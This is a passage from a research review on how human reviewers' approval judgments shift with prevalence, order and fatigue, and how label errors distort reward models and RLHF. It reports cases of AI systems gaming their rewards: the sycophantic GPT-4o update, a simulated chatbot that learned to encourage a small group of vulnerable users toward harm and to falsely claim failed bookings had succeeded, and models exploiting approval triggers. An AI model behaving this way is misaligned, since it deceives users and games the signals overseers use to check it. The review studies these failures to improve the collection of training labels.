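| Levari and colleagues | Dots, faces, research proposals | Not tested | Stricter |
| Lyu and colleagues, 2021 | Dots and abstract shapes | More lenient | Stricter, except for shapes when the feedback condition came first |
| Wolfe | Skin lesions | More lenient | No significant change |
| Lyu and colleagues, 2025 | Blood cells | More lenient | No significant change |
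| Caruso and colleagues | Visual search | Much more lenient | More lenient, but less so |

The last entry follows from the averages. If feedback adds 0.97 to a shift that averages 1.80, the search studies without feedback must still show a shift of roughly 0.8 or more, so feedback can't be the only thing that determines which of the two effects occurs.

The clarity of the target may be part of the explanation, since people judging whether a dot is blue have to decide where blue begins, whereas people searching for a gun already know what one is. According to the 2025 blood-cell paper, concept change is most reliable when the category has no clear boundary and people don't know how common it is. People who already know that targets are rare can become lenient without any feedback. The size of the change in frequency may also matter, since blue dots fell to 10% or less, but melanomas and blast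 cells only to 20%. The evidence on experience is mixed. The blood-cell professionals shifted less than the novices, but Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices across the search studies.

None of these experiments used AI output, so applying their results to it requires judgment. Raters who decide whether answers are "harmful" or "unhelpful" are using vague categories, often without feedback on individual labels, which makes concept change more likely. A programmer approving an agent's commands is looking for a more clearly defined problem and knows that disasters are rare, so leniency seems more likely. The low catch rate in Anthropic's test of dangerous commands is consistent with this, but Anthropic didn't vary how common those commands were.

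### Judging improvement instead of quality

Reviewers may also expect more from a model that has done well before. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this with online workers who trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The workers rated each step on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to +50 (strong reward), with zero for no response.

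The researchers had programmed all the dog's moves. In the first two rounds, a "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted path. In the third round, every dog took the roundabout route, so the workers judged the same first step after seeing different earlier behavior.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
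|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Workers tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad before and punish it otherwise. The "bad" group differed significantly from each of the other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. The workers had also heard in advance how good their dog was and had seen examples, so the experiment shows the effect of the dog's reputation as well as its recent behaviour.

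MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback measures how much better an action is than what the learner would usually do. In reinforcement learning, this is the advantage:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $\pi$ is the learner's current way of behaving. $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total reward it can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then behaves as usual, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from situation $s$ onward. Suppose the roundabout route is worth 6. Taking it has an advantage of $6 - 2 = +4$ for a dog whose usual behaviour is worth 2, but $6 - 9 = -3$ for a dog whose usual behaviour is worth 9.

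Trainers praise a good action less once the learner performs it every time. This would be explained by feedback that reflects the action's advantage, which is the value of the action ($Q$) minus the value of the learner's usual behaviour ($V$). Once the usual behaviour includes the action, $Q$ and $V$ are equal and the advantage is zero. A learner that treats praise as a fixed measure of quality may then unlearn the action, because it interprets less praise as lower quality. MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm, COACH, that treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, and used it to teach a small robot five behaviours.

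The advantage doesn't perfectly match the ratings in the dog experiment. A dog that was "alright" both times hadn't improved or got worse, so its step should have earned about zero, but it received the lowest average rating of the three. The workers may have been punishing the lack of progress, or comparing the dog's behavior with the ideal route as well as with its past behavior.

Ratings of synthetic speech show a related effect on real AI output. Listeners usually rate each clip on a five-point scale, and researchers average the scores. In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023), voices that had done well in a broad test tended to score lower in tests with only high-quality voices, especially if they were among the weaker voices in those tests. *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary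 of a later paper published by the Irish research centre ADAPT, reports that scores in four experiments also depended on which better and worse systems listeners heard in the same test. The experiments repeated and extended a 2013 speech synthesis competition.

The ranking of synthetic voices seems more stable than their scores. Cooper and Yamagishi (2021), in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, collected new ratings for voices from many past competitions and found that they correlated strongly with the original results within each competition. Scores could still have shifted overall, because the correlation would be the same if every old voice lost half a point.

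### Why labels from different months don't share a scale

As a model improves, faults become rarer and reviewers get used to better work. If reviewers become stricter as a result, the approval rate can stay flat while quality rises.

Suppose that 20% of a model's outputs are faulty in January and 5% in July, by a standard that doesn't change. The reviewer's d′ is 1.90 throughout, and $c$ is +0.70 in January. The table shows July with the same criterion, a stricter one and a more lenient one:

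| | January | July, same criterion | July, stricter | July, more lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 20% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Criterion $c$ | +0.70 | +0.70 | +0.19 | +1.20 |
| Approval rate | 84% | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| Sound outputs rejected | 5% | 5% | 13% | 2% |
| Faulty share of rejections | 75% | 39% | 24% | 57% |
| Faulty share of approvals | 9.5% | 2.2% | 1.3% | 3.1% |

With the stricter criterion, the approval rate is 84% in both months, even though the model makes only a quarter as many faulty outputs in the second. A manager who watches only that rate would conclude that the model had not improved in six months. With the more lenient criterion, the rate rises by 12 points instead of 8, which overstates the progress.

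A rejection also becomes weaker evidence of a fault. In January, 75% of rejected outputs are faulty, but by July, when the reviewer is stricter, only 24% are. Part of that fall would occur even if the reviewer's standards stayed the same, because false rejections make up a larger share of all rejections when faults are rare. The rest occurs because the reviewer now rejects 13% of sound outputs instead of 5%. If a developer combines the two months, a sound answer reviewed in July is more than twice as likely to be labeled as rejected as an identical answer reviewed in January.

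A flat approval rate doesn't prove that standards have risen, because the model may not have improved or users may have started giving it harder tasks. None of the studies above followed the same reviewers through successive versions of a model, so the size of the drift in real approval data is unknown.

A change in the standard itself would be harder to see in this table and harder to undo. If reviewers begin to require sources in March, the January approvals include answers they would now reject, however strict or lenient they are about everything else. Shifting the criterion for all the January labels would wrongly change verdicts on answers that do cite sources. Only someone who knows about the new rule can tell which labels it affects.

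## What a model learns from distorted approvals

Reviewers can lean toward approval, let the previous item affect their judgment, get tired and change their standards. The harm to a model depends less on how many labels are wrong than on which outputs receive them. A model can still learn which outputs are better if the errors are spread evenly across all kinds of output, but if they favour one kind, such as flattering answers, it may learn to produce more of that kind.

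### Errors that leave the ranking intact

Let $\eta(x)$ be the chance that an output with content $x$ is sound. Let $a$ be the false-approval rate and $b$ the false-rejection rate. An approval comes either from a sound output that the reviewer judged correctly or from a faulty one that the reviewer let through:

$$P(\text{approved} \mid x) = (1-b)\,\eta(x) + a\,\big(1-\eta(x)\big) = a + (1-a-b)\,\eta(x)$$

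Pan and colleagues use this relation. If $a$ and $b$ are the same for all outputs and add up to less than 1, a higher $\eta$ always means a higher approval rate. Outputs therefore keep their ranking, but the differences between them shrink by the factor $J = 1-a-b$, which statisticians call Youden's index.

In signal detection terms, $a$ is $1-H$ and $b$ is $F$, so $J$ is $H-F$. It is 0.55 for both the lenient Reviewer A and the strict Reviewer B. Suppose one kind of answer is sound 90% of the time and another 70%. A approves 89.5% of the first kind and 78.5% of the second, while B approves 54.5% and 43.5%. With either reviewer, the 20-point gap shrinks to 11 points. To measure the gap as reliably as with a perfect reviewer, a developer needs about three times as many labels from A, or more than five times as many from B.

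In the equal-width model, $H$ is greater than $F$ at every criterion as long as d′ is above zero. Even a strong uniform leaning therefore can't reverse the ranking, but it can make the difference between $H$ and $F$ very small. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught about 14% of dangerous commands. If they also rejected 3% of safe ones, their $J$ was about 0.11.

Lapses have a similar effect. If a reviewer approves a random third of outputs without reading them, their $J$ falls to two-thirds of its usual value.

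### Errors that depend on content

The ranking can reverse if $a$ or $b$ differs between kinds of output. Suppose reviewers reject 5% of sound answers of every kind, but approve 60% of faulty answers that flatter the user and only 20% of faulty answers that don't. If half of the flattering answers are sound, their approval rate is $0.6 + 0.35 \times 0.5$, or 77.5%. If 70% of the non-flattering answers are sound, their approval rate is $0.2 + 0.75 \times 0.7$, or 72.5%. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly will score the flattering answers higher on average. More labels of the same kind will make the estimated approval rates more precise but won't correct the ranking.

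The reversal requires a large bias in this example, because flattering answers overtake plain ones only when reviewers approve more than half of the faulty flattering answers. If the two kinds of answers differed less in quality, a smaller bias would be enough.

Fatigue can also cause errors that depend on an answer's content. Suppose Reviewer A reads every short answer but approves a third of the long ones unread, and 80% of each kind are sound. Reviewer A will approve 84% of the short answers and 89% of the long ones, so training a model on these labels would favor longer answers.

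Content-dependent errors can also be hard to find, because a reward model may fit them as easily as it fits real preferences. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) simulated teachers who compared the movements of virtual robots and made mistakes on particular kinds of pairs, such as very similar ones. A leading method for filtering out wrong labels did much worse with some of these mistakes than with uniformly random ones, and in most settings it did worse than methods with no filter. For a walking robot, however, the filter worked better on errors tied to the size of the robot's joint forces than on random errors.

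### How much random error a model can absorb

Random errors in the training comparisons do little harm to reward models unless they are very common. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of comparisons, and the reward models' performance barely dropped until the share reached 30–40%. The models became less confident, but on one dataset this brought their confidence closer to their real accuracy, which suggests that they had been overconfident.

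*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 simulated comparisons, 33.6% of which differed from a noiseless judge's choice. The scaling trend the researchers had found with noiseless labels persisted, though the fit was slightly less tight. Their theory predicts the same trend for noisy labels, but only with more comparisons.

Other evidence comes from training on mathematics and code, where a program usually approves or rejects each answer. In a common method, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Subtracting the average removes $a$ from the formula, and the remaining gap between sound and faulty answers is proportional to $J$. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how the share of faulty answers, $q$, then changes over time:

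$$\frac{dq}{dt} = -\kappa\,\frac{J}{s(q)}\,q^2(1-q)^2$$

Here $\kappa$ is a learning rate and $s(q)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether the model improves. If $J$ is positive, faulty answers gradually disappear, and random errors only slow this down. If $J$ is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, the model gets worse. The equation also implies that a model can't improve if it never gives a sound answer ($q = 1$), because it has no sound answers to reinforce.

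Rad and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python and added random errors to the rewards. The model improved when $J$ was positive and got worse when $J$ was negative. However, the errors lowered its results within the two passes through the data that they allowed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that at $J = 0.3$ the model scored 14.6 when most errors were false approvals and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 when the rewards were correct.

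The review also reports that some models tolerate reversed rewards better than others. Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% after clean training. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4.

Some of the apparent tolerance may have nothing to do with learning from the labels. In one study in the review, completely random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Researchers disagree about whether the training method amplified skills the model already had or the model had already seen the test questions. Of the 46 training studies in the review, 44 used a Qwen model, so their results may not apply to other models.

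### Wu's choice-blindness study

People sometimes fail to notice when someone replaces the option they chose with the one they rejected, an effect known as choice blindness. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested for this effect in comparisons of AI answers, then measured how wrong labels affect a reward model.

Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of answers. After some of the choices, they saw one answer on a new page under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. Four times per person, the page showed the answer that the worker had rejected. Workers pointed out 18 of these 200 swaps and missed the other 91% (95% interval 86% to 94%). Thirty-nine of the 50 workers missed all four.

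In 42 cases, the worker justified the answer they had not chosen by describing its content. One worker had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer came to be associated with Venus. The page then showed a rival answer, that Lucifer was a planet, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate. Another 71 justifications were too vague to match to either answer. In the remaining 69 cases, or 34.5%, the worker described the answer they had originally chosen.

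Replacing the workers with language models didn't reliably solve the problem. Wu calmly told 15 models, falsely, that they had chosen the other answer. Nine almost always corrected the statement, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 1.5% of the false statements when it could see its earlier reasoning, but 52% when it could see only its choice. When Wu reported a model's choice correctly but urged it to reconsider, models typically gave in about 91% of the time.

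Wu then trained two reward models on about 160,000 existing comparisons after randomly reversing some of the labels. He measured the margin, or how much higher each model scored the preferred answer than the rejected one, on average. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the margin for the model with 86 million parameters, and reversing 32.6% halved it for the model with 2 billion.

The smaller model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer hardly changed:

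| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

Randomly reversed labels can shrink the margin between two answers' scores without changing accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which score is higher. In the label-noise formula, a share $e$ of labels is reversed at random, so an answer that annotators prefer with probability $p$ wins with probability $e + (1-2e)p$. If 95% of annotators prefer one answer and 16.3% of labels are reversed, that answer still wins 80% of the time. The difference in scores that fits these labels falls by about half, from 2.94 to 1.41, but the better answer still has the higher score.

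A smaller margin is therefore not necessarily harmful. A developer could compensate by giving the reward more weight in training, although this would also magnify any other errors in the scores. One sign of such errors was that the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29 as the share of reversed labels rose from zero to 30%.

Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. Picking with the clean model improved the answers, as judged by that same model. Picking with a model trained with half the labels reversed produced no improvement, as expected, since such labels contain no information. Yet that model's own scores kept rising as the number of answers grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the selection was working.

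The damage depended heavily on which labels were wrong. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest margins (the clear cases), the smaller model contradicted the clean one on 23% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the smallest margins (the close calls) instead raised this to 40%. Random reversals did similar damage (44%) only when they affected 50% of labels.

Wu's test of close calls is harsh because it reversed every close label, whereas a reviewer who can't decide between two answers will guess and be right about half the time. The simulated errors in *Revisiting scaling laws* were also concentrated on close calls, but the better answer of each pair was still more likely to win, and the scaling trend persisted. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the 20% of comparisons with the weakest measured preference did the most harm to a reward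 model, and that reversing their labels helped. Reversing mere guesses would have made no difference, so many of those labels were probably wrong.

The 91% figure doesn't measure how stable a single approval is, because Wu's workers chose between two answers. Missing a swap afterwards also doesn't show that the original choice was wrong, and ordinary labelling software records that choice without any swap. Some workers may have noticed the swap without mentioning it, and many of those who described their original choice had clearly remembered something about it.

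The workers' original choices are more relevant. They matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. If every mismatch were an error, and both groups made errors equally often and independently, each would be wrong on about a third of pairs. That would be enough to halve the margin for either of Wu's models. But some of the mismatches surely reflect different tastes.

### Why optimisation favours false approvals

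If reviewers approve a faulty kind of answer too often, training on the reward model's scores makes the main model produce it more often. Reviewers' mistakes about that kind of answer then matter more.

For training with a KL penalty, the ideal result has a simple form. An output's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation. Suppose the model initially gives flattering answers 10% of the time, and the reward is the approval rate from the earlier example, 0.775 for flattering answers and 0.725 for plain ones:

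| Strength $\beta$ | Flattering answers | Approval rate | Sound answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 73.0% | 68.0% |
| 20 | 23% | 73.7% | 65.4% |
| 50 | 58% | 75.4% | 58.5% |
| 100 | 94% | 77.2% | 51.1% |

The approval rate rises at every step while the share of sound answers falls, because reviewers' errors favour flattery. If reviewers instead approved 20% of faulty answers of both kinds, the same optimisation at a strength of 20 would cut flattering answers to less than 1% and raise the share of sound answers to nearly 70%.

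Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two situations directly. They trained language models to add and subtract decimals, with each answer approved or rejected by a program they had given different errors. Random errors mostly delayed learning, and so did many systematic false rejections. Even when the program rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

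Systematic false approvals did much more damage. When the program approved any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word and stopped improving too early. When the trigger was "python", the model wrote code and made up its output. Gupta and Joshi report final success rates of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for correct approvals.

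The initial number of false approvals poorly predicted how well the models turned out. In one version, the program also accepted wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. When Egashira and colleagues restricted this tolerance to one side, the program accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the models ended up worse, probably because they learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

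Human reviewers are less predictable than these programs, which may offer some protection. In the same experiments, a trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because correct answers were a better way to earn approval. Training also can't reinforce a kind of answer unless the model sometimes produces it, but this is a weak safeguard against flattery, which language models produce readily.

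In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse cases where a user states a false belief and the model can either correct it or agree, which is a form of sycophancy. They prove that light optimisation makes agreement more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones, and less common if they have a lower one. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can be enough to make agreement more common.

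They also trace the reward back to the annotators. Whether it favours agreement depends on how strong the annotators' preferences are, as well as how often they prefer agreement. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but 99% prefer the correction in the tenth. The average log-odds for agreement are $0.9\ln(0.6/0.4) - 0.1\ln(0.99/0.01) \approx -0.09$, so the reward favours correction.

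To see how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 answers agreeing with the belief and 64 correcting it for each question. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score for about 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others. The results support the theory about optimisation, but they don't show that annotators caused the higher scores for agreement, because the researchers tested finished reward models and not the labels used to train them.

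Shapira and colleagues also suggest that the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answer, since that person may share the mistaken belief. They haven't tested this. If they are right, users' thumbs ratings are riskier than labels from paid raters who judge other people's conversations.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training.

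OpenAI still considered the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A biased reward may do little harm while a better one outweighs it, so how rewards are weighted can matter as much as the quality of each.

The company had also tried the update on a small number of users before the release. It looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the model, and the results were positive. This test could easily share the bias of the training data, because if users reward agreeable answers in training, they will probably reward them in a test too. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions, which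 it later called the wrong decision.

The episode is the clearest public example of approval data contributing to a harmful change in a widely used model, but it doesn't show how much the thumbs data contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI published no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs data. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment.

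### When only a few users reward bad answers

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a small minority of users approve of harmful answers. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that was already safety-trained, with repeated rounds of KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models simulated the users.

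In one setting, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful things they wanted to do, such as taking drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage that 2% and to treat the others normally. It told them apart by their background descriptions, which portrayed the 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the descriptions didn't say this directly.

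An average error rate would almost completely hide this problem. If 2% of users approve every harmful answer and the rest make no mistakes, $a$ is 0.02 and $J$ is 0.98 overall. But $a$ is 1 for those vulnerable users, and a model that can recognise them can treat them differently. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the change either, because they contained no such users.

In another setting, a booking tool failed and users couldn't see the error. They tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot reported the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it began to talk users out of travelling. Filtering did reduce harmful behaviour in several settings. Mixing in standard safety data improved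 the model's scores on the safety tests but did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

The study's main weakness is that no real users took part. The researchers wrote the rules for which answers vulnerable users would reward, and they acknowledge that one of their settings, in which users had a good experience after taking bad advice, was unrealistic. The experiment is good evidence that training can teach a model to single out a small group of users, but not that 2% of real users would reward encouragement to take drugs.

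Evidence from real people seemed to support the general concern. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, human evaluators checked a model's answers before and after training. The paper reports that the evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on question answering and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming, and that they approved more wrong answers. Williams and colleagues cited the paper as making their own simulations more credible.

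However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed the code and found serious bugs. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they say these bugs made the training unrealistic and may explain much of the result. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. All three still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and Carroll also co-led the study with simulated users.

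One example from a real product is Cursor's coding agent, whose reward depended partly on the edits it made. The agent learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

They argue that such problems are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code will complain. In their tests, training on live responses made users 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up and increased the share of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28%. The argument is reasonable for code that fails within the hour, but less convincing when a user leaves happy with a false answer or wrongly believes a booking was made.

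## Better ways to collect approvals

When reviewers' errors favour one kind of output, collecting more labels in the same way doesn't help. A developer can instead change the question, the order of the items, the length of the sessions or the feedback reviewers get on their mistakes. Each change has a drawback, usually extra judgments or more false rejections. Much of the evidence comes from people searching pictures for letters, weapons or tumours, and only some from people labelling text.

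### Forced choice

In a forced choice, a reviewer sees two outputs and says which is worse, so the criterion no longer matters. If exactly one of the two is faulty, an unbiased reviewer with a d′ of 1.90 picks it about 91% of the time. The same reviewer is correct about 83% of the time when judging one output at a time with a neutral criterion.

Forced choice can remove the tendency to miss rare targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe an earlier experiment in which people picked the item that most resembled the target instead of saying whether a target was present. They no longer missed more targets when targets were rare, but they picked something in every display, including the many that had no target. When other researchers also asked whether the chosen item was a target, the effect came back. A developer who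 asks "Which answer is better?" and then "Is it good enough?" should expect the same problem with the second question.

The 91% figure also applies to few real pairs. If 5% of outputs are faulty and a program pairs them at random, only 9.5% of the pairs contain exactly one faulty output. In about 90%, both outputs are sound, so the choice reflects taste or small differences in quality.

An output's position can also bias the reviewer's choice. If a reviewer treats the right-hand output as if it had 0.5 extra units of evidence against it, the left-hand output wins 64% of comparisons between equally good outputs. A new model whose answers always appear on the left will therefore look better than it is. Showing each model's answers on the left in half of the comparisons removes this advantage on average, though individual verdicts are still noisier than they would be without the bias.

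A developer could also ask reviewers whether each output is better or worse than one fixed example that barely meets the standard. Every reviewer would then use the same visible threshold. Reviewers would have to read more, and the method works only if the example is similar enough to the outputs for a meaningful comparison.

### Confidence ratings

A reviewer who answers on a four-step scale, from "clearly sound" to "clearly faulty", uses three cut-offs. If those cut-offs are at −0.70, 0 and +0.70, a single pass gives the labels that strict Reviewer B, a neutral reviewer and lenient Reviewer A would have given, and the developer can choose between them later. If 5% of outputs are faulty, keeping only those rated "clearly sound" gives a training set that is 0.4% faulty. Keeping everything except those rated "clearly faulty" raises that share to 2.2% but retains far more sound outputs.

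Ratings can also reveal changes that yes-or-no answers hide. In *You shall not pass*, Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020) asked 91 students to rate, from 1 to 6, whether a face and the photo on an identity card showed the same person. When the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no, d′, a measure of discrimination, was about the same however rare the fake cards were. But the ROC curves from the full scale showed slightly worse discrimination when 20% of the cards were fake than when 50% were.

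The scale adds a little time to each judgment, and reviewers may use it differently. Benwell and colleagues also found that people's confidence depended heavily on their previous rating. The extreme steps can be hard to measure, because a reviewer like this one would call only two or three of 50 sound outputs "clearly faulty". EduPanel's experts gave useful graded answers about an AI system's ratings, so the method has been tested on AI output at least once.

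### Stated costs and rewards

Developers can shift reviewers' criterion by telling them how much each type of error matters. If 5% of answers are faulty and a false approval does 19 times as much harm as a false rejection, the formula for the best cut-off gives a neutral criterion. The instruction could read, "Letting one faulty answer through is as bad as rejecting 19 good ones."

Moving from A's lenient criterion to a neutral one would catch about 12 more of the 50 faulty outputs in a set of 1,000, but it would also reject about 115 more sound ones. People usually move their criterion less than the harm from each kind of error justifies, so the developer has to measure the result and perhaps adjust the instruction.

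Rewarding reviewers can help, but their expectations about how common faults are may matter more. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all rewards were equal. When reward and frequency favored different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. In the greenhouse gas task by Beck and colleagues, which is much closer to AI review, a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference.

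The wrong reward can create a new bias. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of workers who decide whether products match the search "paella pan" and earn a bonus for every match they find. A bonus for every fault found would likewise encourage false rejections. Rewarding correct decisions on both faulty and sound known-answer items is safer, with rewards weighted by the stated seriousness of each kind of error.

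### Order of items and questions

To reduce sequence effects, Mathur and colleagues recommend showing each worker the items in a separately randomised order. The influence of the preceding item then averages out as more workers judge the same output. This requires only a small software change, but it doesn't correct a bias that all workers share.

Giving a second reviewer the items in reverse order, as in some of the mammogram data that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues used, can also balance out gradual tiredness. In a batch of 100, the first reviewer's tenth item is the second reviewer's ninety-first, so every item has the same average position.

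The order of the questions also matters. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment by Beck and colleagues in which people labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They called 46.6% of the tweets hate speech when that question came first, but 39.3% when it came second. The share they called offensive changed less, from 33.8% when that question came first to 35.4% when it came second.

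A developer can use each question order for half of the judgments. This gives an average of about 43% hate speech and shows how much the order matters. But it doesn't show which order gives the better answer, so the developer may still need to clarify what separates the two categories.

Reviewers also need a realistic first impression of the material. In the paella pan example, Draws and colleagues suggest that reviewers might accept an ordinary saucepan as a match if the first few products they saw had nothing to do with cooking. A few practice items of typical quality would reduce that risk. This advice has less support than the advice to randomize the order, because the checklist identifies possible biases without measuring them.

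### Breaks and shorter sessions

Researchers know more about how performance declines than about which breaks prevent it. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% during 30 minutes of a monotonous task. But the review *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* reports that findings on how long people should work without a break often seem contradictory, possibly because the jobs studied differ so much.

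One experiment gives little reason for confidence that breaks restore accuracy. In *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, about 30 people did a monitoring task in four ten-minute blocks, with a break before the last one. Time on task explained about 12% of the variation in accuracy left after accounting for the other factors (partial eta squared = 0.124). After the break, accuracy was still lower than in the first block and not detectably better than just before the break. But everyone had the break, so the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without it.

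Letting reviewers set their own pace may matter more. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention a study of 22 airport baggage screeners who set their own pace and showed only limited signs of a decline in performance. Quotas and payment per item could take that control away from reviewers of AI output.

A break is also unlikely to correct a shifted criterion. In Wolfe's skin-lesion study, one block still affected blocks more than two hours later. Very short sessions have a drawback too, because workers scoring translations showed the strongest sequence effects in the first third of a batch. A moderate session with a pause in the middle is a sensible compromise, but no experiment on AI labelling has established the best length.

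Draws and colleagues add that workers should know how long a task is before they start. Someone who expects 10 items and finds 50 may finish them carelessly because they have already spent time on the task.

### "Unsure" and "undo" buttons

An "unsure" button lets reviewers avoid guessing. Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 1.90 and a neutral criterion presses it whenever the evidence is within 0.35 of the cut-off. They will skip about 18% of outputs and be right on 88% of the rest, compared with 83% if they had to answer every time. They would have been right on only 58% of the outputs they skipped, so the developer loses little information.

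The main evidence for giving reviewers an "unclear" button comes from surveys, and its effect on labels for AI training remains largely untested. Reviewers may also differ in when they use it, with one marking an output unclear when another would approve or reject it. If they use it mostly for difficult or politically sensitive answers, leaving those answers out would make the training set unrepresentative. A developer can send them to another reviewer instead, but this requires more judgments.

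For a coding agent, an "unsure" answer could pause the action and show what the command would do. This would help most when the prompt contains too little information for anyone to judge the command.

Reviewers notice some of their errors a moment after making them. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people searching for rare targets often knew they had missed one but had answered too quickly. They caught many of these mistakes when they could correct their last response. Allowing corrections helps less when the task is hard. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) cite difficult searches in which it didn't reduce the effect of rarity. An undo button is still worth including because it is easy to add, but it can't reverse a command that has already deleted a file.

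### Known-answer items

A developer can calculate a reviewer's d′ and $c$ by including known-answer items, some faulty and some sound, whose labels were settled in advance. Airport security has used such items for years. Becker and colleagues describe Threat Image Projection, which inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners when they have found one. Screeners whose monthly results are too low must take more training.

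Along with faulty answers, a developer should include sound answers that look suspicious, such as a correct but surprising statistic. If every sound answer is obviously fine, reviewers will hardly ever reject one, and a change in their criterion can then look like a loss of sensitivity, as Skinner and Giesbrecht warn.

Extra faulty items also make faults more common, which can reduce misses. In the best-known test, as Chen and Howe describe it, Wolfe and colleagues showed people, without feedback, 1,000 simulated baggage X-rays, 2% of which contained a weapon. They also inserted ten bursts of 40 images with feedback, and half the images in these bursts contained a weapon. People then missed weapons no more often in the images where weapons were rare than in the bursts. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, this was the only one of seven manipulations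 that improved detection of rare targets.

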